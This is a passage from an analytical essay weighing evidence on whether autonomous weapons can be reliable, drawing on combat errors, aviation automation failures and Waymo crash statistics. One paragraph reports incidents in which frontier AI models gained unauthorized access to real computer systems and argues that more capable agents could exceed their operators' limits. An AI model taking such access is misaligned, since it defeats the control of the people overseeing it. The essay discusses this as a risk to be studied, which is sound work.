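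An enemy usually needs to know something about the program to design a trick like the turtle, and can learn it by collecting weapons that crash or fail to explode. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, when it exploded near a target its software had selected, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials said the drone's code revealed the types of objects its makers had trained it to recognize and attack. An enemy with this information knows what to hide and what to imitate.

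Breaking into the weapon's computer would be worse still. A hacker who took over a remotely piloted aircraft would have to fly it. With an autonomous weapon, as Defense One points out, he would only need to change its general instructions, and the weapon would carry them out itself.

Armies invented camouflage and decoys to fool people, long before computers existed. Scharre claims that people still have some natural resistance to deception. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces may well dismiss it as a clumsy trick, and one who receives the coordinates of his own base will assume that someone has made a mistake. But the A-10 pilots at Nasiriyah and Basra acted on plausible but false reports from their own side, which shows that this resistance is limited.

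Even so, soldiers differ from one another, so a decoy that fools one crew may not fool the next, whereas every copy of a program has the same weak spot. Engineers can fix it in every copy, but only after they find it.

### Judgment and close combat

Cummings describes four levels of reasoning, each building on the one below. A drone uses skill to stay steady in the air and rules to stay inside a certain area and take pictures there. A pilot needs knowledge to make a new plan when no rule fits. Expertise remains useful even when there is no obvious answer and many facts are missing.

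She says machines already do well at tasks based on skill and rules, and AI might succeed at a simple attack, such as striking a building on a sunny day. But she thinks no drone can yet handle tasks that require knowledge or expertise, and the confusion of war demands both. Computer vision can fail even to tell a truck from a tank, and it often mislabels objects with high confidence. This mistake may do no harm on a reconnaissance drone, but an armed drone that makes it could kill the driver.

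Her example of a decision that takes expertise is the American bombing of a factory in Iraq in 1991. A sign outside, in English, labeled it a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. Someone had to weigh what the plant had produced before, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why they had put up a sign in English.

It is hard to imagine a target recognizer settling that question. But humans made the decision in 1991, and people still disagree about whether the factory was a legitimate target. The example shows that some targeting decisions are very difficult, but it doesn't show that humans make them well.

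Cummings wants governments to ban generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from controlling any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can predict the AI's "hallucinations", or fabricated answers. Much of her evidence comes from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. In one study, it succeeded at only about 12 percent of planning tasks without significant human help. Companies have since released far more capable models, so such figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

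Her condition does not depend on those figures, though, because it concerns whether people can predict the errors, not only how common they are. If engineers knew that shadows in tunnels caused a vision system to make errors, they could fit brighter headlights. They can't prepare this way for an error that might occur anywhere, even if it is rarer.

Cummings also concedes to her opponents that generative AI in weapons could probably not mature in simulation alone. Developers of driverless cars learned how often their cars would brake for objects that were not there only after collecting data on real roads. The public bears the risk of experiments with cars, but Cummings does not accept that it should do so with weapons, so she proposes building large physical test ranges.

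Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from his own mistake. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, they had taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

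Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he still opposes letting it make the decision. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is little clutter and sensors can easily tell objects apart. A street in a ruined city is full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and civilians who move unpredictably, and the enemy is trying to blend in. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The pixels may be the same in each case, so a person has to infer the intent from the context.

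Ramos's story doesn't show that a machine would do worse on such a ridge, though he may be right that it would. He had air support, good communications and elite troops, and human judgment still failed. Every report he received pointed the same way, so a machine with only those reports would probably have fired too. People also misread the kind of scene he describes, as the American soldiers in Kunar did when they inferred hostile intent from children who were cutting grass.

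Ramos's contrast between street and sky is more convincing, though identifying targets in the sky is harder than he suggests. Radar can find an aircraft against an empty background without revealing who is in it. The Vincennes shot down an airliner, and in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down an American jet, both in the sort of low-clutter setting that he considers suitable. The main advantage of the open sea and sky is that they contain fewer civilians and fewer kinds of object to confuse. Arkin and Lewis, who are much more hopeful about machines, would also start by using them in similar places, so they agree with Ramos on this point.

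### Whether better AI removes brittleness

The main reply to the pessimists is that only crude machines are brittle. A more capable system can take account of more variables, so fewer situations fall outside what it was designed to handle. Scharre accepts this. According to Ramos, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and other prominent defense figures go further and expect more data and computing power to close the remaining gaps.

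Simpson's diagnosis partly supports them. He blamed his program's failure on the training data, not the algorithm, and he did not want the Air Force to give up. Where real pictures are scarce, engineers can train a program on synthetic data, artificial pictures generated from real ones. This should help with angles and lighting they know they have missed, but it is less clear how it would help with situations they have not thought of.

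Common sense might fill that gap. Unlike the alarm clock, a present-day AI assistant told to wake its owner at 7 p.m. could well ask whether the owner meant the morning. Companies train such models on vast amounts of text about how people live. A weapon that used such a model might take into account that a long object on a truck beside a barn is more likely to be a pipe than a missile. It could then sometimes detect that its instructions no longer fit the situation, which pessimists say machines cannot do.

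It is hard to tell how much robustness has improved, because the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force tested AI that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Officials were delighted with the results, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, but the algorithms could still produce bad or nonsensical options, which people had to watch for. This was a planning exercise, so it does not show whether programs have become better at recognizing objects from new angles. There seems to be no public repeat of Simpson's test with current software.

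The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an association of specialists in how people work with machines, stated in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) that AI still could not perform reliably in complex real-world environments where lives are at stake. But the works it cites for that claim date from 2021 and 2023, and its evidence that AI often perceives the world wrongly is a 2024 comparison of humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses. The newest studies it cites, from 2026, concern AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and report faults such as false accounts of what an agent has done. The statement is good evidence of what these specialists believe, but weaker evidence of how reliable the latest vision systems are.

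Even a large improvement would not answer Scharre's other objection, that extra capability is a "double-edged sword". A system has to be more complex to handle more situations, and that complexity makes its behavior harder for even a trained operator to predict. He thinks it is a misunderstanding to call such systems unpredictable, because they may behave predictably and safely nearly all the time, but nobody can say with confidence under what conditions they will stop doing so.

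Operators can avoid limits they know about, so a weapon that fails rarely but unpredictably can have a worse record than one that fails more often in known conditions. Suppose an old weapon would fail in 20 of every 100 missions, always in fog or in towns. Its commander uses it only for the other 80, and it never fails. A newer weapon would fail in only two of the 100, but nobody knows which two, so the commander uses it for all of them and gets two failures.

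The comparison is incomplete, however, because someone still has to carry out the 20 missions in fog and towns. If soldiers go instead and make one serious error, the old arrangement is still safer, but if they make four, the new weapon is safer. Whether a weapon that can handle more conditions but has less clear limits is an improvement depends partly on how well people do in the hardest conditions, where their record is not good.

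The risk of failure in unforeseen conditions also depends on how well engineers can identify a complex system's limits beforehand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a certification process before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know the conditions in which a weapon is most likely to fail. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned in 2023 that the Air Force's existing test methods do not carry over directly to AI.

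### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

Amodei does not object to such weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical for American security. But he objected that, without proper oversight, no one could rely on them to show the judgment that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist.

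The Department of War, as the American government now calls the Defense Department, wanted AI companies to agree to "any lawful use" of their products. Amodei said it threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and force it to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. The label would forbid defense contractors from using Anthropic's software, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. HFES reported that by 5 March Anthropic had lost its government contracts and received the label. HFES considered the company's position consistent with the scientific record.

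None of these measures is evidence against the claim about reliability. The department was insisting on its right to decide how to use the models, and it could do so even if it privately agreed that they were not ready to choose targets. Amodei adds that Anthropic offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, and that the department did not accept.

Amodei's claim deserves some weight because companies seldom tell a large customer that their product isn't good enough, and Anthropic suffered for doing so. But his statement contains no test results, and Anthropic had a second dispute with the department at the same time, over domestic surveillance, that had little to do with reliability. The claim also applies only to frontier models, so it isn't evidence that older weapons such as the Harpy are unreliable. About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the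 early 1980s, long before frontier models existed, as Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its frontier Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, a fault that has little to do with brittleness.

A rigid machine, like the alarm clock, keeps following its instructions after they have stopped making sense. An agent that gets into systems it has no permission to enter is flexible, but it does not stay within the limits its operators intended. Greater capability could fix the rigidity and make this second fault more dangerous, because a more resourceful agent has more ways to exceed its authority. A weapon built on such a model might correctly recognize the farm truck and its pipe and still attack something its commander had put off limits.

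## What automation did to flight safety

Airliners are the optimists' favorite example, and their safety record is about as good as the optimists claim. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides large jets into four generations. The first, from 1952, had dials and early autopilots. The second, from 1964, had better autopilots and automatic throttles. The third, from 1980, added screens, navigation computers and alarms that warn of high ground ahead. The fourth began with the Airbus A320 in 1988 and uses fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail and can limit any command that would make the plane lose control.

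Airbus compares jet generations by their fatal accidents per million flights, averaged over ten years. The last available averages are 2.45 for the first generation, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. Jets made about 35.2 million flights in 2025. At these rates, that many flights would result in about 86 fatal accidents in first-generation jets and one or two in fourth-generation jets.

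The actual number for 2025 was three, or 0.09 per million flights. Airbus left out the year's deadliest crash because investigators had not yet classified its cause. That crash, of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad, killed 260 people, and including it would raise the rate to 0.11.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, uses a wider count that includes many accidents in which nobody dies. It recorded 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, down from 1.42 in 2024, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Yet deaths rose from 244 to 394, mainly because of two crashes.

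### How much of the credit belongs to automation

Comparing the oldest and newest jets exaggerates how much automation improved safety. Airbus's average for the first generation ends around 1981, and its average for the second generation ends around 2008. Since the early jets, engines have become more reliable and radar coverage has spread. In the 1980s airlines also began routinely training crews to share work and question a captain's mistakes. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. A first-generation jet with a modern crew in modern airspace would surely crash less often than once in 400,000 flights.

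Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both averages cover 2016 to 2025. The newer jets had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight. Some of that gap may reflect who flies the older jets and where. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its planes made 79 percent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, although software contributed to both of that model's fatal crashes. But moving those crashes to the fourth generation would raise its rate by only about 0.01, so most of the gap would remain.

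The types of accident are more informative than the totals. Pilots sometimes fly a working plane into the ground without realizing it is there, which is called controlled flight into terrain. The rate of fatal accidents from this cause was 87 percent lower in the third generation of jets, which introduced terrain alarms, than in the second. Fatal loss of control in flight was 91 percent less common in the fourth generation than in the third, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, which records no such accident in a fourth-generation jet in the past decade. Both declines were in accidents the new equipment was designed to prevent, though training against them improved too.

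These two technologies give the pilot different roles. A terrain alarm compares the plane's position with a map and sounds a warning, but the pilots have to pull up. The American trade association NBAA (2026) credits such alarms with a 98 percent fall in airline flights into terrain over two decades. Fly-by-wire protection overrides the pilot by limiting how steeply the nose can rise, however hard the pilot pulls. Terrain alarms, one of aviation's greatest successes, therefore left the decision with a person, much like Lewis's proposed AI that would warn soldiers they may be looking at civilians.

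The airlines' safety record comes from two trained pilots working with automation, and airlines have not tried flying without pilots. Accident statistics also leave out the flights on which pilots corrected the automation before anything serious happened. The record is therefore better evidence for semi-autonomous or supervised weapons than for fully autonomous ones.

### A computer that takes over from fighter pilots

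Fighter aircraft provide a stronger case for letting a machine act on its own. Flying into the ground causes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some of these pilots lose their bearings, and others faint when a hard turn drains blood from their brains. Engineers gave the F-16 six warning systems over the years, but the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and the alarms often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

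The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the plane itself. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map and picks out the highest ground ahead. It also keeps calculating the path the jet would follow in an emergency climb. When that path is about to touch the ground, the software takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

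The hard part was keeping the software from interfering when pilots flew low on purpose. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew toward the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The pilots did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so engineers set the system to act only when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained.

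The engineers call the time available for starting an automatic climb the "nuisance budget." It starts when a pilot would no longer find the climb annoying, and ends when the hardest possible climb would only just clear the ground. Earlier systems used height instead of time, but a height that is safe in level flight may be far too low in a steep dive.

The designers also ranked their requirements. The system must first avoid causing harm, such as by putting the jet into a dangerous maneuver. Its second priority is to avoid interfering with the mission, and its third is to prevent a crash. The designers would therefore rather miss some crashes than intervene needlessly, but they still aimed to prevent 98 percent of crashes of the kind that had happened in the past.

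Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. He also describes a student pilot who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. The student's jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. When the jet was less than four seconds from hitting the ground, the software rolled it upright and made it climb.

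The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the tally is undated and may now be higher. The Air Force had predicted that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Few of these pilots could have saved themselves with less than a second left, although nobody can prove that all of them would otherwise have died.

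The Air Force had halted the program in the 1990s, partly because of faulty statistics. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study behind the decision had not divided its figures by hours flown. After doing so, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

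Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will start installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation after one of its older F-16s disappeared on a night flight in January 2026. Before the crash, the pilot had reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. Auto GCAS might not have saved him, because it also needs position data from the aircraft.

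This is the clearest military case of a machine successfully taking over from a person, but its task is much easier than choosing targets. The ground is fixed and undisguised, and engineers can map it beforehand. A needless climb usually just wastes a few seconds and annoys the pilot, whereas a needless attack can kill people. The closest equivalent in a weapon would be a device that stops a soldier from firing at a hospital. A weapon that put "do no harm" first would hold its fire in uncertain cases, though on Montgomery's imaginary destroyer that could kill the crew.

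Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much may fly more recklessly, which would offset some of the safety it adds.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. High over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the copilots had to fly by hand. The flight computers also dropped their protection against stalling, which needs reliable speed readings.

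One copilot pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, which means its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy was to push the nose down. French investigators found that the crew never understood they were in a stall, although a warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute of the first fault, so the pilots again had a working aircraft, and it was still miles above the ocean. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the plane hit the water, killing all 228 people on board.

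The stall warning probably added to the confusion. Engineers had programmed the computers to reject the angle readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable at such speeds. The plane's measured speed fell below that limit, so the warning stopped while the plane was still stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, as if lowering the nose had been a mistake. The rule was sensible for almost every flight, but the engineers had apparently not planned for an airliner falling at such a low measured speed.

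Unlike Simpson's overconfident target recognizer, the autopilot stopped when its data became unreliable. But this left two startled pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, which, according to the investigators, they had not been trained to do. An optimist could reply that a machine that held the nose and engine power steady for a minute would probably have saved everyone.

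Pilots of small aircraft still have a similar problem. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports an American safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and part is lack of practice. Automation can prevent many errors while making people worse at handling those that remain.

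### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the computers on Air France 447, which handed control to the pilots, the software on the 737 MAX repeatedly took control from them. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added a program called MCAS that countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

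On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, reportedly with help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. The next morning a different crew took off in the same plane. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down. He then handed over to the first officer, who did not manage to hold the nose up. The plane dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

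Boeing then reminded airlines how to switch off the motor. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after it left Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

MCAS operated as programmed on both flights, like Scharre's alarm clock. A pilot could see that the nose was not too high, but the program did not check its sensor's reading against the aircraft's other sensor.

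Certification had not caught this, and the first crash did not lead to a quick fix. After the Lion Air crash, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after the second crash, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. The repaired MCAS compares both sensors, and pilots can always overpower it.

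Auto GCAS and the original MCAS both moved an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval. But Auto GCAS acts only at the last moment and then returns control to the pilot, while MCAS could act repeatedly on one false reading. Fighter pilots know Auto GCAS is there and can see when it is about to act, whereas the Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed. It seems that a machine can safely override people in some circumstances, but only if its designers have thought hard about what happens when it is wrong.

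### The Airbus recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. They regained control and landed in Tampa, where at least 15 people went to the hospital. Airbus traced the problem to a flight control computer and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data when it ran a recent software version. About 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service, needed a fix.

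Airbus told airlines on 28 November to fix the fault before the planes flew again, and regulators made this compulsory. On most planes, technicians restored an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Some older planes needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 planes still needed the fix, and the fault had not caused a crash.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many supposedly separate systems fail together. Here, software spread the fault to thousands of planes but also made it quick to remove. The repair depended on other things too. The first plane survived, so investigators had the aircraft, its recorded data and the crew. Airbus knew which planes had the faulty version, and regulators could order every airline to act.

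Airlines could also ground their planes for a few hours and cancel some flights. A commander who learned during an attack that a ship's missile defenses had a similar fault would have to choose between a faulty defense and a much weaker one.

### Orderly skies and disorderly wars

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a general reason why automation that works in peacetime may fail in war. He argues that today's AI automates prediction, by which he means filling in missing information, such as the name of an object in a picture. People still have to supply good data and judgment about what matters. For example, a program that forecasts rain can't decide whether you should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet. Businesses can supply both data and judgment because laws, technical standards and shared expectations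 make their world fairly orderly, but war breaks out where such institutions are weak.

Lindsay tests this against eight conditions under which machine learning works well, proposed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The conditions include plenty of examples to learn from, clear feedback on whether a decision was right, and a task that does not change quickly. Lindsay thinks war makes almost all of them hard to meet. Only tolerance for error looks easier, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss, but they tolerate much less error in a hostage rescue or anything nuclear. He also points out that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the task will change faster and the AI will become less reliable.

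Airliners fit Lindsay's argument well, though his article is not about them. They follow agreed routes, controllers keep them apart, and everyone involved wants the plane to land safely. Engineers can also learn from tens of millions of flights a year.

Some of this order survives in war, especially in the uncluttered sea and sky that Ramos considers suitable for autonomous weapons. Lindsay accepts that war is never completely chaotic, and expects automation to do best at its most routine tasks, especially logistics and administration. But orderly airspace protects people only if everyone with a weapon respects it. In July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 on a normal route over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Airbus's accident rates exclude this attack and all other military action, sabotage and terrorism, so they measure how safe flying is only when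 nobody is trying to bring down the plane.

Ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France 447 by chance, but an enemy would try to fool a weapon's sensors. Lindsay expects enemies to also move the fighting to regions and kinds of target that the weapons weren't trained for. Commanders would then have to decide whether the weapons' instructions still made sense, perhaps before noticing that anything had changed.

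Armies would also find it harder than airlines do to learn from accidents. International rules call for an investigation after an airliner crashes and encourage the investigators to publish what they find. Even this system has delays, which worry IATA, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Militaries do investigate their own crashes, and Mapes's work shows how useful that can be. But when a weapon kills the wrong people in enemy territory, investigators can't reach the witnesses or wreckage, and a munition that explodes usually destroys any data it carried. Publishing the findings to help allies correct a fault would also show enemies how to exploit it.

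Faults that slip past testing are also harder to correct during a war. Lindsay quotes David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile defense system. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only because programmers keep fixing it in the field, sometimes traveling to ships by helicopter. A missile defense battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such fixes.

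Militaries can certify equipment before using it, as aviation regulators do, although certification failed with the Boeing 737 MAX even without an enemy. They come closest to the airlines in crew training. But a fully autonomous weapon has no crew who can take over, and no third pilot who happens to be in the cockpit and can help.

Lindsay is too pessimistic in places. He suggests that armies of fully autonomous robots may be impossible, and that war at machine speed will always be ten years away. Drones that select their own targets have already killed people in Ukraine, though this doesn't show that they are reliable. Early flying was very dangerous, and governments and airlines built today's orderly system over decades, often in response to crashes. Armies could build parts of such a system by recording every engagement, sharing reports with allies and withdrawing a weapon as soon as it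 shows a serious fault, but not the parts that would need the enemy's cooperation.

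## What driverless cars show so far

City streets are a harder test for a machine than the skies. Controllers keep airliners apart, while a car has to cope with cyclists, double-parked vans and children who run into the road. Driving is still an easier test than war, because an enemy would try to fool the machine and other drivers seldom do. But driverless cars let researchers compare how actual people and actual machines perform.

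Most of the useful evidence comes from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. Engineers class these taxis as Level 4, which means they do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. Other companies also run driverless cars but don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

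### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the company's figure of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

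The improvement depends on the type of crash. At the human rate, the cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, instead of 93. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, perhaps because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. They give more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Otherwise a collision between two human drivers would count as one crash spread over both drivers' miles, which would make people look nearly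 twice as safe as they are.

Finally, the researchers raise their estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent.

Waymo has an interest in a good result, but it publishes its data and has put its method through peer review. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 87 to 99 percent.

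### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. This was difficult mainly because companies had to report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while people often don't report real crashes.

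In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. That left 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, in about 50 million miles. They compared these with police reports covering about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas.

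| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

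Waymo's cars clearly crashed less often overall, by 68 percent. There were too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to draw any conclusions about them. Waymo's later data, which cover more than five times the distance, show 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists, so the high ratio in the table was probably due to chance.

The two studies differ widely on how often human drivers have injury crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gave extra weight to the busiest streets, while the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area. Even against their lower figure, Waymo's cars had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes in the city. The cars therefore do seem to have fewer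 injury crashes than people, but the exact percentage depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

The check is also only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gives a reason to be wary of those descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party, but a language model given only the descriptions produced the same result for just seven.

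Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing the kinds of crashes driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than the number. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Based on the recorded points of contact in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Braking too abruptly might produce the same pattern by causing driverless cars to be hit more often, but according to the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars don't seem to be hit more often than other cars.

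Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better than they should. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty. In Jang's data, 28 percent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only occupied cars. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82 percent rarer. This is a good answer, and having fewer people exposed to harm is a real benefit too.

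The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can beat this average without being "safe," and that whether it drives as well as a person *could* is a separate, equally legitimate question. That second question is the relevant one when comparing an autonomous weapon with a well-trained soldier.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

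IIHS found no deaths in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars up to the end of 2024, but the cars had driven only 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about one fatal crash over Waymo's mileage. A fleet exactly as dangerous as people would have had none about a third of the time.

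By June 2026 the expected number of fatal crashes had risen to about six, but a fleet no better than human drivers could by chance have had anywhere from about two to 11. Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a statistical finding on deaths, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. The combined figure is encouraging, because whatever prevents serious injuries probably prevents deaths too. But it can't rule out a rare kind of failure that kills people while adding little to the number of injuries, which is the kind that pessimists about autonomous weapons worry about.

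Total harm also depends on how far the cars drive. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could add traffic. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced to cause more injury crashes overall. It is hard to imagine taxis adding that much driving, but easier to imagine cheap drones being used that much more than the weapons they replace.

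### Chains, floods and school buses

Some of the remaining crashes look strange. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because the software sometimes failed to detect thin or nearly stationary objects, such as chains and gates. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports 16 collisions, none with injuries. NHTSA said that several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid." Two earlier recalls followed collisions with a towed vehicle, whose movement the software had predicted wrongly, and with a utility pole.

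A chain across a driveway is a simple obstacle for a person, who knows what it is for, but Waymo's software was not designed to handle one and kept driving by default. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA's inquiry began, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, and it had updated every car by the end of 2024.

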